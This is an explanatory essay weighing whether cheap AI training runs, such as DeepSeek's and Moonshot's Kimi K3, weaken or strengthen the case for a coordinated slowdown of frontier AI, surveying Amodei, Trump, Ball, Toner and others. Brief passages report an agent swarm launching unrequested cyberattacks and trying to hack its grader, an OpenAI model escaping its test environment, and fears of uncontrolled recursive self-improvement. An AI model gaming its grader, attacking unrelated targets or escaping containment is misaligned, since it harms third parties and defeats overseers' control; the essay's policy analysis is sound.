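# Do cheap AI training runs, such as DeepSeek's, weaken or strengthen the case for pacing frontier AI development?

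## What pacing means and how DeepSeek entered the argument

Pacing means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than is possible, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. The frontier consists of the most capable AI models at a given time, including unreleased ones. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked for the tools to pace the frontier, and in September several of those companies' chief executives said that development should slow down. A slowdown seems most feasible if only a few very rich companies can build such models, since a few companies can make an agreement and monitor one another. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already given people a reason to doubt that so few companies could build them. In January 2025 it became famous for a strong model built from one it had released a few weeks earlier. It put the cost of the earlier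 model's final training run at only $5.6 million.

### From a training run to a price

A language model is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training finds good values for them in two main stages. In the first, pre-training, the developer has the model predict each next fragment of a vast body of text. An algorithm compares each prediction with the fragment that came next and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. After trillions of predictions, the model has learned grammar, many facts and a fair amount of programming.

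Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, a grader (a program, a person or another model) scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more common. Mathematics and programming suit this stage because a program can check many of the answers. Developers rely on reinforcement learning to make reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer.

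Both stages come down to arithmetic. Compute means the amount of calculation, or the chips that supply it, and for a training run people count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them one addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb for pre-training is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × fragments of text

Take a model with 100 billion parameters and a training text of 10 trillion fragments. The rule gives 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If one chip gets through 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, a realistic rate for a good data-centre chip of 2024, the run needs about 4.2 million chip-hours, or 5,000 chips for five weeks. At $2 per chip-hour the bill is $8.3 million. In general:

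price of a run = chips × hours × hourly price per chip

Developers often use a rental rate for the last term even when they own the chips. The price falls when chip time gets cheaper or when algorithmic efficiency improves, meaning that a training method yields more capability from a given amount of compute.

This formula covers a single run. The final-run cost is the price of the chip time for the one training run that produced the released model. The development cost is everything the developer spent to produce that model, including experiments, failed runs, staff, data, chips and the final run. The final-run cost can be used to estimate roughly what a second developer would pay in chip time if it already had the recipe and made no mistakes, but not what it cost to find the recipe. Both costs matter for pacing because a slowdown might affect making an advance differently from repeating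 one.

### What the advocates of pacing ask for

The phrase caught on with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July 2026 statement by employees of frontier AI companies that carries 1,171 signatures. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. They write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They say society may need more time, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the means to slow everyone together. They therefore want the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for a coordinated slowdown. As Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to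 pace AI*, they were asking only for the option to slow down later, not for anyone to slow down yet.

Amodei went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for slowing the growth of capabilities. In January 2026 he had still regarded a slowdown as basically impossible because he thought autocracies would carry on if democracies eased off, according to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026). In the September text, he gave two reasons for changing his mind.

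One is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. Amodei thinks progress has been drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mostly because current models help build the next ones. He fears that this loop, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

The other is the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, named after the maker of ChatGPT and a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A swarm of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for on targets unrelated to their task. They also tried to hack the grader scoring their work. The damage was small. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a swarm with the same inclinations and greater abilities could take over machines across the whole internet.

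He also explains that he saw little sense in slowing down when others proposed it in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively. Researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He believes alignment researchers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability.

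The plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, without waiting for others.
- Coordination among democracies. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult without government support.
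- Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Global coordination could be shallow or deep. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei considers a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible agreement. Getting rivals to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side its deterrent. He thinks going from extremely fast to somewhat fast "gives up relatively little strategic advantage".

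Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and in the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, uses the word in the same sense, saying that progress will stay rapid but should be slower than it could be (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on the day of the first essay. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg objected to a coordinated slowdown.

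So far the slowdown is small. Anthropic has put off pre-training its next model until at least January 2027 (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait for such models, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days almost indescribably inadequate and thinks the companies should simply stop. Stopping is a coherent position, but a different proposal from pacing.

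Pacing also has no settled mechanism. The policy writer Anton Leicht, who complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, sorts the candidates in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) into input limits (put fewer resources, such as compute, into AI development), safety gates (require a developer to meet a safety standard before it goes further) and speed limits (allow only so much progress in a given period). Cheap training does not affect these equally. Input limits will often need a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. Such a threshold covers a smaller share of capable models as developers learn to get more capability out of less compute. A safety gate depends on what a model can do, whatever it cost to train. But someone still has to know that the model exists, and Amodei's proposed legislation would cover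 only companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh's summary in *AI* (2026).

### DeepSeek in January 2025

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, released a model named V3 at the end of December 2024. Its technical report estimated that the final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours and cost $5.6 million, at $2 per chip-hour, excluding earlier research and experiments. Few people outside the field took much notice until 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model it had made by applying more reinforcement learning to V3. R1 came close to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on tests of mathematics and programming, although US export controls had cut Chinese companies off from the best American chips. R1 was also an open-weight model, which means anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. Within a week, DeepSeek's app was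 the most popular free download in Apple's American store, and the chipmaker Nvidia had lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day. OpenAI said it had seen signs of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other model's abilities. Many people around the world cited the $5.6 million as the cost of building R1, though it covered only V3's final training run.

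### Three answers, and two parts to the case

DeepSeek was a follower, meaning a developer that reaches capabilities similar to the frontier leaders', but later and usually with less compute. The lag is the time between a capability first appearing at the frontier and a follower matching it. Do cheap runs by followers weaken or strengthen the case for pacing the leaders?

Some people argue that cheap training runs weaken the case for pacing because, if a few million dollars buys a strong model, too many developers can build one for any agreement to hold, and restraint among the leaders just lets the others catch up. Others argue that cheap runs strengthen the case, because any dangerous capability that appears at the frontier will soon be cheap enough for almost anyone, so preparation has to come first. A third group thinks cheap runs change little, since the leaders can apply the same efficient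 methods to far more chips, and who is ahead will still depend on compute.

People who give these answers are often talking about different things, because the case for pacing has two parts. One is that slowing down is desirable, meaning that the world would be better off for it. The other is that it is feasible, meaning that the relevant developers could be brought to slow down and to keep doing so. The distinction is an old one in this literature. *Coordinated Pausing*, a Centre for the Governance of AI paper on what developers should do when one of them discovers a dangerous model, includes among its research questions how "desirable and feasible" a joint scheme would be. Anthropic's writing on recursive self-improvement covers both. The company said that the ability to slow global AI development would "likely be a good thing", as To Vima reported. It also said that a meaningful slowdown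 would take "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries", a passage that appears in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Those labs would also need a credible way to show that they had slowed, as Scientific American noted.

Cheap training can make slowing down more desirable but less feasible. Suppose the cost of the final training run for a model able to break into most company networks falls from a billion dollars to five million. Defenders then have more reason to want extra time before any such model exists, but the number of developers who would have to slow down also rises, perhaps from a handful to hundreds.

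If the leading labs slow down on their own, they can delay the frontier only by the length of their lead before a follower takes over, however much they slow. Suppose they slow to half speed while a follower nine months behind continues at full speed, unaffected by what they do. The follower catches up after 18 months, by which time the leaders are nine months behind where they would otherwise have been. If they slowed to three-quarters speed, the follower would need 36 months to catch up, but the delay would again be nine months. Parekh relays Amodei's estimate that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Even twelve months would only just reach the year or two that he hopes for.

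Amodei's answer has two parts, and both affect that ceiling. Export controls on chips are meant to lengthen the lag, and an agreement with China would slow the follower too. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise a critic of Anthropic's strategy, agrees with him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that there are other ways to restrain China and that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Whether it stays large enough depends on how much followers can do with few chips and how much of their speed comes from the leaders.

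## The view that cheap training weakens the case for pacing

There are two arguments that cheap training makes pacing a mistake. The catch-up argument is that pacing would fail because developers who train cheaply would overtake whoever slowed down. The lost-profits argument is that a pacing policy is unnecessary because cheap open-weight models reduce the profits that pay for larger training runs, so frontier development slows without one. Few people state either argument in full. Most give only one or two of the premises while discussing something else, such as export controls or whether AI companies will ever make money.

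### The catch-up argument

In its strongest form, the argument runs:

1. Developers with far less money and compute than the leaders can train near-frontier models.
2. Some of these developers will carry on at full speed when the leaders slow down.
3. They can keep advancing without the leaders' help, so they will go past the leaders instead of stopping level with them.
4. A dangerous model is at least as dangerous in their hands as in the leaders'.

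Therefore a slowdown costs the leaders their lead and makes nobody safer.

Cheap training raises the number of developers who would have to cooperate. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said in Information Age's *Trump doubles down on AI amid calls for slowdown* (2026) that slowing the frontier should not be too hard, because only "half a dozen companies" have the resources to push it forward. If each developer has a 95% chance of keeping to an agreement, whatever the others do, the chance that all six keep to it is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. With 60 developers, it is 0.95⁶⁰, or less than 5%. Real developers do not decide independently (one Chinese law could bind every company in China), so the second figure is too low. Still, if near-frontier training is cheap, there is reason to doubt Walsh's count of half a dozen.

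### Trump's objection

US President Donald Trump has made the best-known political version of this argument. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's first essay, a reporter in Ireland asked him whether the industry should slow down. Trump replied that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Around the same time, he wrote on social media of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and argued that China would benefit most from a slowdown, according to *Trump tells Americans not to 'kill the golden goose'* (2026).

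He had reasoned this way for months. In May he called off the signing of an executive order on AI, hours before the ceremony, because he thought it might weaken America's lead (Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, 2026). In July, after an OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment, he told Mitchell that he was considering controls (*Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls*, 2026). But he did not want to restrict American companies so much that "all of a sudden we come in second to China". On the day of his September summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, he expected no agreement on guardrails. He wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and said that China did too (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

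None of these remarks concerns the cost of training, and the objection would apply just as well if Chinese models were expensive. Trump did react to DeepSeek in January 2025, but he called it a "wake-up call" for American companies and welcomed the Chinese advance, as Nolan reported in *Trump calls DeepSeek a 'wake-up call' for U.S. tech* (2025). He told Mitchell that the United States was ahead "by a lot", but a large lead would let American companies slow down for a while and still be in front. Low training costs would fill this gap in his reasoning, because they give a reason to fear that even a large lead could disappear quickly.

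His objection also assumes that China would not slow down. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese state media rejected Amodei's proposal as an American strategy of containment. That makes an agreement look less likely, but it also fits poorly with Trump's claim that a slowdown would be a gift to China, since state media would have no need to attack a proposal that helped China.

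David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, instead told companies to slow down if they find their unreleased models frightening, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" (quoted in Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026). But the catch-up argument applies most strongly to a company that slows down alone, which is why Amodei asks for coordination.

Some commentators who side with Trump also argue from grounds other than cost. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sees two ways to win the AI race, owning the open-weight models that everyone else builds on and reaching superintelligence first, and thinks pacing would damage both. As evidence of how far Chinese models have already spread, he cites three billion downloads in six months of Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. But those downloads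 are weak evidence of whether Alibaba could take the lead at the frontier.

### Analysts who start from low cost

Better-informed people also defend the premise that small budgets suffice. Many of them did so in July 2026, when Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup with about 300 employees, released its model Kimi K3. Early assessments put it just behind the best American models. A few days earlier, the chip-analysis firm SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier".

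Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, replied that export controls and the American investment boom both rest on the assumption that compute determines capability. Somaia thinks a small lab with good judgment can "compress the compute needed to make a frontier model", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, partly agreed, saying that talent and strong research had made up for much of the deficit. He added that Chinese companies can easily rent chips outside China. If Moonshot did so, it used more compute than outsiders counted.

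Somaia limited the claim to making a model and said such a lab might not be able to afford to run it for customers. Moonshot's experience fits that. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within three days of unveiling K3 because demand had outgrown its computing capacity.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who used to build open models at the institute Ai2, comes closer to saying that followers might overtake the leaders. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, he notes that Chinese labs have raised orders of magnitude less capital than their American rivals. Moonshot says K3's design and training recipe turn compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its previous model's did, and Lambert expects such gains to keep adding up. He thinks K3 should raise most people's estimate of the chance that China takes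 the lead outright through more efficient training. But he doesn't think this is the most likely outcome, and expects American companies to keep making the best models because they can raise more money.

Xi committed China to open-source AI in the week of K3's release. Lambert's simplest explanation is that the Chinese government does not see meaningful risk in current frontier models. If so, it has little reason to slow down.

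Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society accepts the low costs but rejects the conclusion in Lindsay's interview *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. By his figures, China spends $50 billion to $80 billion a year on AI and comes within 2% or 3% of American benchmark scores, while the United States spends over $1 trillion. A leader may pay 10 or 100 times as much as a company that matches it weeks or months later. He mentions a Chinese food-delivery company that trained a near-frontier model on 50,000 Chinese-made Huawei chips.

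Yet Graylin dismisses the idea that China would not slow down as "complete BS". He says China already regulates AI more strictly than Europe does: its internet regulator has checked 700 or 800 models before release, and developers are liable for harm. Most Chinese labs also care more about getting AI into industry than about building the most powerful system. This is decent evidence that China will regulate AI, but weaker evidence that it would accept a slower pace, since Graylin also says the rules have not slowed Chinese companies much.

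People who argue from cost mostly support the first premise, and they disagree about whether China would go along. Their argument also assumes, usually without saying so, that followers could keep advancing without the leaders. Moonshot's K3 does not settle whether they could. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought its results "impossible to explain through distillation alone", so Moonshot was doing more than copying outputs. But a company can do excellent original research and still be following a path that others have shown to work.

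### The lost-profits argument

People who welcome cheap models can reach the same verdict on pacing from the opposite direction:

1. Many companies can host the same open-weight model, so competition pushes its price down towards the cost of running it.
2. Once such a model is close to the frontier, most customers will no longer pay much more for a leader's model.
3. The leaders pay for larger training runs out of their profits, and out of money from investors who expect bigger profits later.
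4. With less of that money, they train smaller models or train them later, and the frontier slows.
5. It slows soon enough, and by enough, to give safety work the time that pacing would have given it.

Therefore pacing is unnecessary.

The central steps of this argument come from Dean Ball, who helped to draft the Trump administration's AI action plan and now leads OpenAI's strategic futures team. On 17 July 2026, the day after K3's release, he wrote that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" and "deter further AI capex" (capital spending on things like chips and data centres). When people objected, he replied that open models spread capable AI about as fast as closed ones do but slow the advance of the frontier, as Chizhik explains in *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (2026). He reasoned that few investors will put billions into a training run if a free competitor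 soon matches the result.

Ball had described the mechanism in June, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. A leading company earns back the cost of a model in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and earns $500 million a month above its running costs until a cheap rival matches it. If the rival takes nine months, the company collects $4.5 billion and has $1.5 billion left for the next model. If the rival takes four months, the company collects only $2 billion and has to raise $1 billion from investors to cover the shortfall before it can fund a larger run. Investors may still provide the money, but only if they believe a later model will earn far more.

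Ball was warning that governments would end up as the only funders of frontier models, an outcome he calls "full AI communism". He works for a company that competes with open models, which is a reason to check his claim but not to dismiss it.

Lambert, who likes open models, thinks Ball is right about the economics. He says the leading companies have less profit to reinvest, and that they raise less in later funding rounds because investors value them less. He thinks this will slow the arrival of the most transformative models, though not by enough to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies. He considers this good for society because, with AI spread more widely and power less concentrated, people have "more time to figure out the hard problems of new capabilities".

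This is very close to the benefit Amodei hopes to get from pacing. But Lambert does not say that policy is unnecessary. In the same Interconnects essay, he calls for more coordination and a crash programme to build up independent evaluators of AI models. He also wants the best closed models to stay several months ahead of open ones, to give society time to prepare. So the fifth premise, that the market would provide enough delay at the right time, goes beyond what Ball and Lambert argue. It is also demanding, because Amodei fears a dangerous swarm of agents within six to twelve months, and a company with a disappointing funding round can still use the chips it has already bought.

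Other people in the July exchange disputed whether open models slow anything. Neil Chilson, formerly of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that Ball's claim holds only if speed means how fast models are developed, since putting AI to use is also progress. This objection matters little for pacing, because its advocates want to slow the development of frontier models. Krish Ray, a developer, made the more relevant point that wide distribution may be the most effective way to speed up progress. Graylin suggests this would happen because open models let two or three million researchers around the world contribute, while a closed lab has a few thousand at most. People have made about 200,000 variants of Qwen. Ball accepted that open models might speed things up in the short term but kept his view about long-term funding. The blogger continuouswritting, in *Open-source communism*, doubts that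 view too, because AI has not behaved like the ordinary markets on which Ball bases his intuitions.

*AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026), a Vox article from the end of July, supports the premise about customers. Investors had valued OpenAI and Anthropic at nearly $1 trillion each, partly because they thought the huge cost of frontier models would keep competitors out. Then Chinese companies released three much cheaper models in two months, all nearly as capable as the American ones. If cheaper newcomers can regularly surpass each advance, frontier AI could become a low-margin business. The article presents this as both promising and dangerous, and does not offer thin margins as a substitute for safety policy.

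It is uncertain how many customers would leave. One investor expects open models to handle 95% of companies' queries eventually, with the other 5% perhaps going to OpenAI or Anthropic (Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). If companies pay very high prices for the hardest 5% of the work, that revenue could still fund a lot of training. Lambert wrote in *Open and closed models are on different exponentials* (2026) that the largest debate about the future balance between open and closed AI is whether users will keep paying dramatically more for the top closed models.

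### Why the arguments pull apart

According to the catch-up argument, followers will keep going and overtake the leaders, while according to the lost-profits argument, the whole field will slow. They cannot both be wholly right, because the first assumes that a developer can push the frontier forward cheaply, and the second assumes that a developer can reach it cheaply only after someone else has.

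Lambert suspects that the Chinese labs are efficient partly because catching up costs less than inventing. If that explains all of their efficiency, then when the leaders slow down, the followers will close the gap and have to slow down too, since nobody ahead of them is showing what works. The leaders would lose their lead, but the frontier would slow, which is the purpose of pacing. If followers can also make new advances cheaply, however, the leaders' lost profits would not slow the frontier for long, because developers who never needed those profits would take the lead.

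Cheap models might also slow American companies while Chinese ones carried on. In *Flooding the AI Frontier*, bturtel argues that a price war favours Chinese labs because they depend less on the promise of profit to raise money, but doubts that China could undercut American AI as effectively as it undercut American manufacturing. State funding of AI, which Ball fears, could have a similar effect, since a government that wanted the lead could keep paying for larger runs after private investors had stopped.

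The catch-up argument therefore depends on the claim that developers with little money and compute would continue past the leaders if the leaders slowed down. The lost-profits argument depends on the claim that cheap open-weight models reduce the leaders' spending on larger training runs.

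## The view that cheap training strengthens the case for pacing

People who want AI development to slow down often cite the same cheap models as people who want the leaders to keep racing. Those who favour slowing down make three arguments. The preparation argument is that any capability that frontier developers reach soon becomes affordable for many others, so society needs time to build defences before a dangerous one first appears. The amplification argument is that the richest developers also use efficient methods and get stronger models from them, so cheaper training speeds up the frontier. The dependence argument is that followers learn from the leaders' published methods and outputs, so slowing the leaders slows everyone. The first two arguments are about whether pacing is desirable, and the third is about whether it is feasible.

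### Time to build defences

The preparation argument starts from two cost trends that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, describes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Training the best model of the day costs more every year, but the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls dramatically. Something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

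A government that cares only about the most powerful systems can therefore monitor a few huge data centres. But a model that can help a novice attack the power grid stays dangerous after more powerful models appear, and the number of people who could have one keeps growing. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until the authorities had to monitor anyone with a large enough plot of land.

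To get from there to pacing takes four premises:

1. Within a few years of a dangerous capability first appearing, many people can afford it.
2. Some of them will have no safeguards, or will want to do harm.
3. Adequate defences take longer to build than those few years.
4. A slower frontier gives the defenders more time.

Some cited DeepSeek as evidence that many people could soon afford such models and that not all of them would be careful. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, said in VinFuture's *'AI godfather' sounds the alarm on growing risks in the AI race* that DeepSeek had shown that advances "can be made cheaper". He feared that terrorists would use open-weight models like it for cyberattacks or even bioweapons. He called for reporting rules, legal liability and eventually treaties. He also imagined a deal in which the countries that build advanced AI share the wealth with others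 in return for their not building dangerous versions.

The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* adds that nobody can detect misuse or enforce guardrails once a strong model runs on the user's own hardware. This problem comes more from publishing a model's weights than from cheap training, since even one expensive open-weight model would cause it. Cheap training makes it harder to prevent because more developers can train and publish strong models.

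Shakeel Hashim, who edits the newsletter Transformer, wrote in *The problem with DeepSeek* that the company's apparent negligence made international safety agreements more urgent and strengthened the case for keeping advanced chips from China. In January 2025, Amodei had argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's success made export controls on chips even more important.

The premise about slow defences is plausible. Toner's examples include reworking the security of critical infrastructure, screening orders for synthetic DNA and preparing to scale up vaccine production quickly, and none of these is a job for one summer. The time available may be short. In May 2026 Amodei put China six to twelve months behind in dangerous hacking capabilities, and Kimi K3 came out ten weeks later, according to Axios. (A model can be strong in general without matching the leaders at hacking,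 so K3's release does not by itself refute the estimate.)

The argument's weak premise is that a slower frontier helps, and the people who developed the rest of the argument mostly do not assert it. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) observed that controlling which systems get built, and who gets them, becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and concluded that society should put more effort into adapting. Toner calls the interval between a capability's arrival at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and suggests two ways to lengthen it, neither of which is slowing the frontier. One is to delay the spread, for instance by keeping new frontier models private for a while. The other is to forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, so that work on defences can begin sooner.

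Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst, does draw that conclusion in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Hammond says that, until recently, humans worked slowly enough to leave gaps between new models, which researchers and defenders used to catch up. He thinks those gaps are already too small, leaving defenders only a narrow window to prepare for open-weight equivalents of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. Once AI does the research, he expects very large jumps in capability, along with methods that fit any given capability into a much smaller model. He therefore argues that the handful of companies involved should agree to put artificial buffers between the jumps.

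The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, reaches a more cautious version of this conclusion. It warns that automated AI research could leave even less time to prepare in fields where attackers benefit before defenders do. It proposes setting thresholds for risky kinds of automated research. When a company crosses one, incentives would encourage it to shift chips and staff to safety research, society's defences or putting existing AI to use. The plan would give defenders more resources as well as more time, so it relies less on the premise that delay alone will help.

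### Efficient methods in the hands of the leaders

Shortly after DeepSeek released R1, many commentators predicted that AI companies would need fewer chips. The research group Epoch AI replied, in *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*, that a better training method has two effects. It lets more developers reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and it raises the performance a developer can expect from the largest run it can afford (the performance effect).

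A simple formula shows why both happen:

effective compute = actual compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a new method triples training efficiency. A follower with 2,000 chips can now do what used to take 6,000, and a leader with 100,000 chips can do what would have taken 300,000. The follower gains an ability that already existed elsewhere, while the leader may gain one that no model has had before.

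Only some ways of saving money have both effects. Epoch AI says distillation mostly widens access, because the copying model learns to do what another model can already do. It expects V3's main innovations to help even in runs of unprecedented size. These include a more efficient way for the model to keep track of earlier text and a better way of dividing work among its specialised parts. The amplification argument therefore applies to DeepSeek's savings from engineering, but hardly to any from copying.

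Philosopher Simon Goldstein and law professor Peter Salib made the same point about DeepSeek in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025). They argued that if the company could match OpenAI's o1 with a modest cluster, it could presumably make something far better with a massive one. Leading labs also have an advantage in finding efficient methods, since testing whether an idea still works at scale takes a lot of compute. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI says that experiments account for most compute spending at AI labs.

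Epoch AI was writing about investment and drew no conclusion about safety. This bears on pacing because faster progress at the frontier brings dangerous capabilities sooner, with less safety research done by then. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the July 2026 statement, wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, but "right now I kind of wish it was harder" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

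The argument fails if the leading companies keep the savings from cheaper training instead of spending them on more compute. Epoch AI accepts that they might, if AI stops getting more useful as it gets more capable. Computing as a whole followed that pattern, as its share of GDP rose to about 1% by 2000 and then fell after the dot-com crash, although chips kept getting cheaper. So far, AI companies have instead increased their spending on compute more than a thousandfold while training methods improved. This shows that efficiency doesn't always reduce spending, but not how much of the increase efficiency caused.

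Cheap training can also speed up frontier development by intensifying rivalry. Bengio worried that DeepSeek would push the superpowers to race harder and overlook safety. Clarke (2025), in *AI arms race 'risks amplifying the existential dangers of superintelligence'*, reported Bengio's warning that investing in computing power without oversight is dangerous. The race could accelerate even if DeepSeek's methods were useless to everyone else, because a frightened leader can buy more chips.

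### If the followers depend on the leaders

The dependence argument is a reply to Trump's objection. If followers advance largely by learning from the leaders' models and papers, and could not quickly replace that source with their own research, they will slow down when the leaders do, even without an agreement. An AI safety FAQ, *If the US slows down AI research won't China just get there*, offers an early version, based on how much Chinese AI work draws on research published abroad.

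The boldest version appeared in August 2026, in MTS Live's *America First*. It starts from a tension between two common views, sometimes held by the same people: that China might overtake the United States without global coordination, and that Chinese labs have advanced by copying public American models. If Chinese progress depends heavily on copying, coordination among American labs alone might slow AI development worldwide without a treaty. *America First* acknowledges that this is speculation and that its evidence is mostly "a few interesting tweets", including a rough estimate by the researcher Gavin Leech of what went into Kimi K3. It therefore proposes a new statistic, the proportion of each foreign release that derives from the public capabilities of American models. If that proportion is high, unilateral American action might work nearly as well as a global agreement, and much faster.

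This would be worth measuring, but the proportion alone would not settle the matter. Suppose 60% of a Chinese model's improvement came from American models. The lab might have copied because it had no other way to improve, or because copying was cheaper than doing the research. In the second case, it would slow down for a while and then start doing the research. Like Bakker, Brookings doubts in *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* that distillation alone could explain K3, which suggests that Moonshot has some capacity to do the research itself.

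The proposal also has a loophole. MTS Live suggests that American companies could keep their lead by slowing their releases while their internal progress continues at closer to the old speed. That might hold back the followers, who can learn only from what they can see. But Amodei's fears about recursive self-improvement concern what happens inside the companies, so slower releases would not address them.

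Supporters of pacing differ on how much to rely on American action. Dean Ball, who signed the July statement despite his warnings about open models, thinks pacing could begin with just the United States and China. Hammond would wait to involve China until the American companies have learned to coordinate with each other. IFP and Anthropic would both lengthen the American lead by making distillation harder, which is in tension with the dependence argument. A follower that can no longer copy falls further behind, but it makes any further progress on its own, so an American slowdown will restrain it less.

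Others argue that the same copying makes racing pointless. Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI safety company Conjecture, made this argument nine days after R1's release in *DeepSeek shows the stakes for humanity couldn't be higher*. He described DeepSeek's methods as engineering tricks that other teams could easily repeat. In The Spectator Australia's version, he wrote that any American innovation would reach other countries within months, so talk of a lead was "a fleeting illusion" unless governments restricted research on the most powerful systems. He wanted a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, which goes well beyond pacing. Kenneth Rogoff, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, makes a similar argument in *The AI arms race is putting safety last* (2026). He writes that if China can imitate or steal every major American breakthrough, a permanent race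 is "a recipe for disaster" and safety will require some international cooperation.

Goldstein and Salib make this argument with game theory. In their example, two people run a ten-mile race in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner with a head start of nine and a half miles might reasonably race, but two runners who start together would do better to call it off. So the closer China comes to catching up with the US, the more both countries gain from a truce.

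They make an important exception for races with momentum, where each further step ahead is worth more than the last. A country that already leads such a race has reason to run harder. AI that speeds up AI research would create this momentum. Their argument is therefore strongest if China is level with America, and weaker if China is a dependent follower some months behind.

### The leaders' shorter head start

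The most serious objection to the preparation argument accepts nearly all of it, but holds that pacing takes time away from defenders and gives them nothing in return. Suppose a dangerous capability will become cheap at about the same date whatever the leading companies do. If they slow down, they reach it later but everyone else gets it no later than before, so the period in which only the leaders have it is shorter. That period is valuable because a company with the first model able to find serious flaws in widely used software can help fix them before attackers have anything similar. Toner thinks using frontier models for defence works to some extent and in some cases.

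The objection is much weaker against the fear of losing control of AI, which Amodei relies on heavily in his case for pacing. A long head start doesn't protect anyone if the leaders' own model is the danger, and Toner is much less confident that adaptation would help against that risk.

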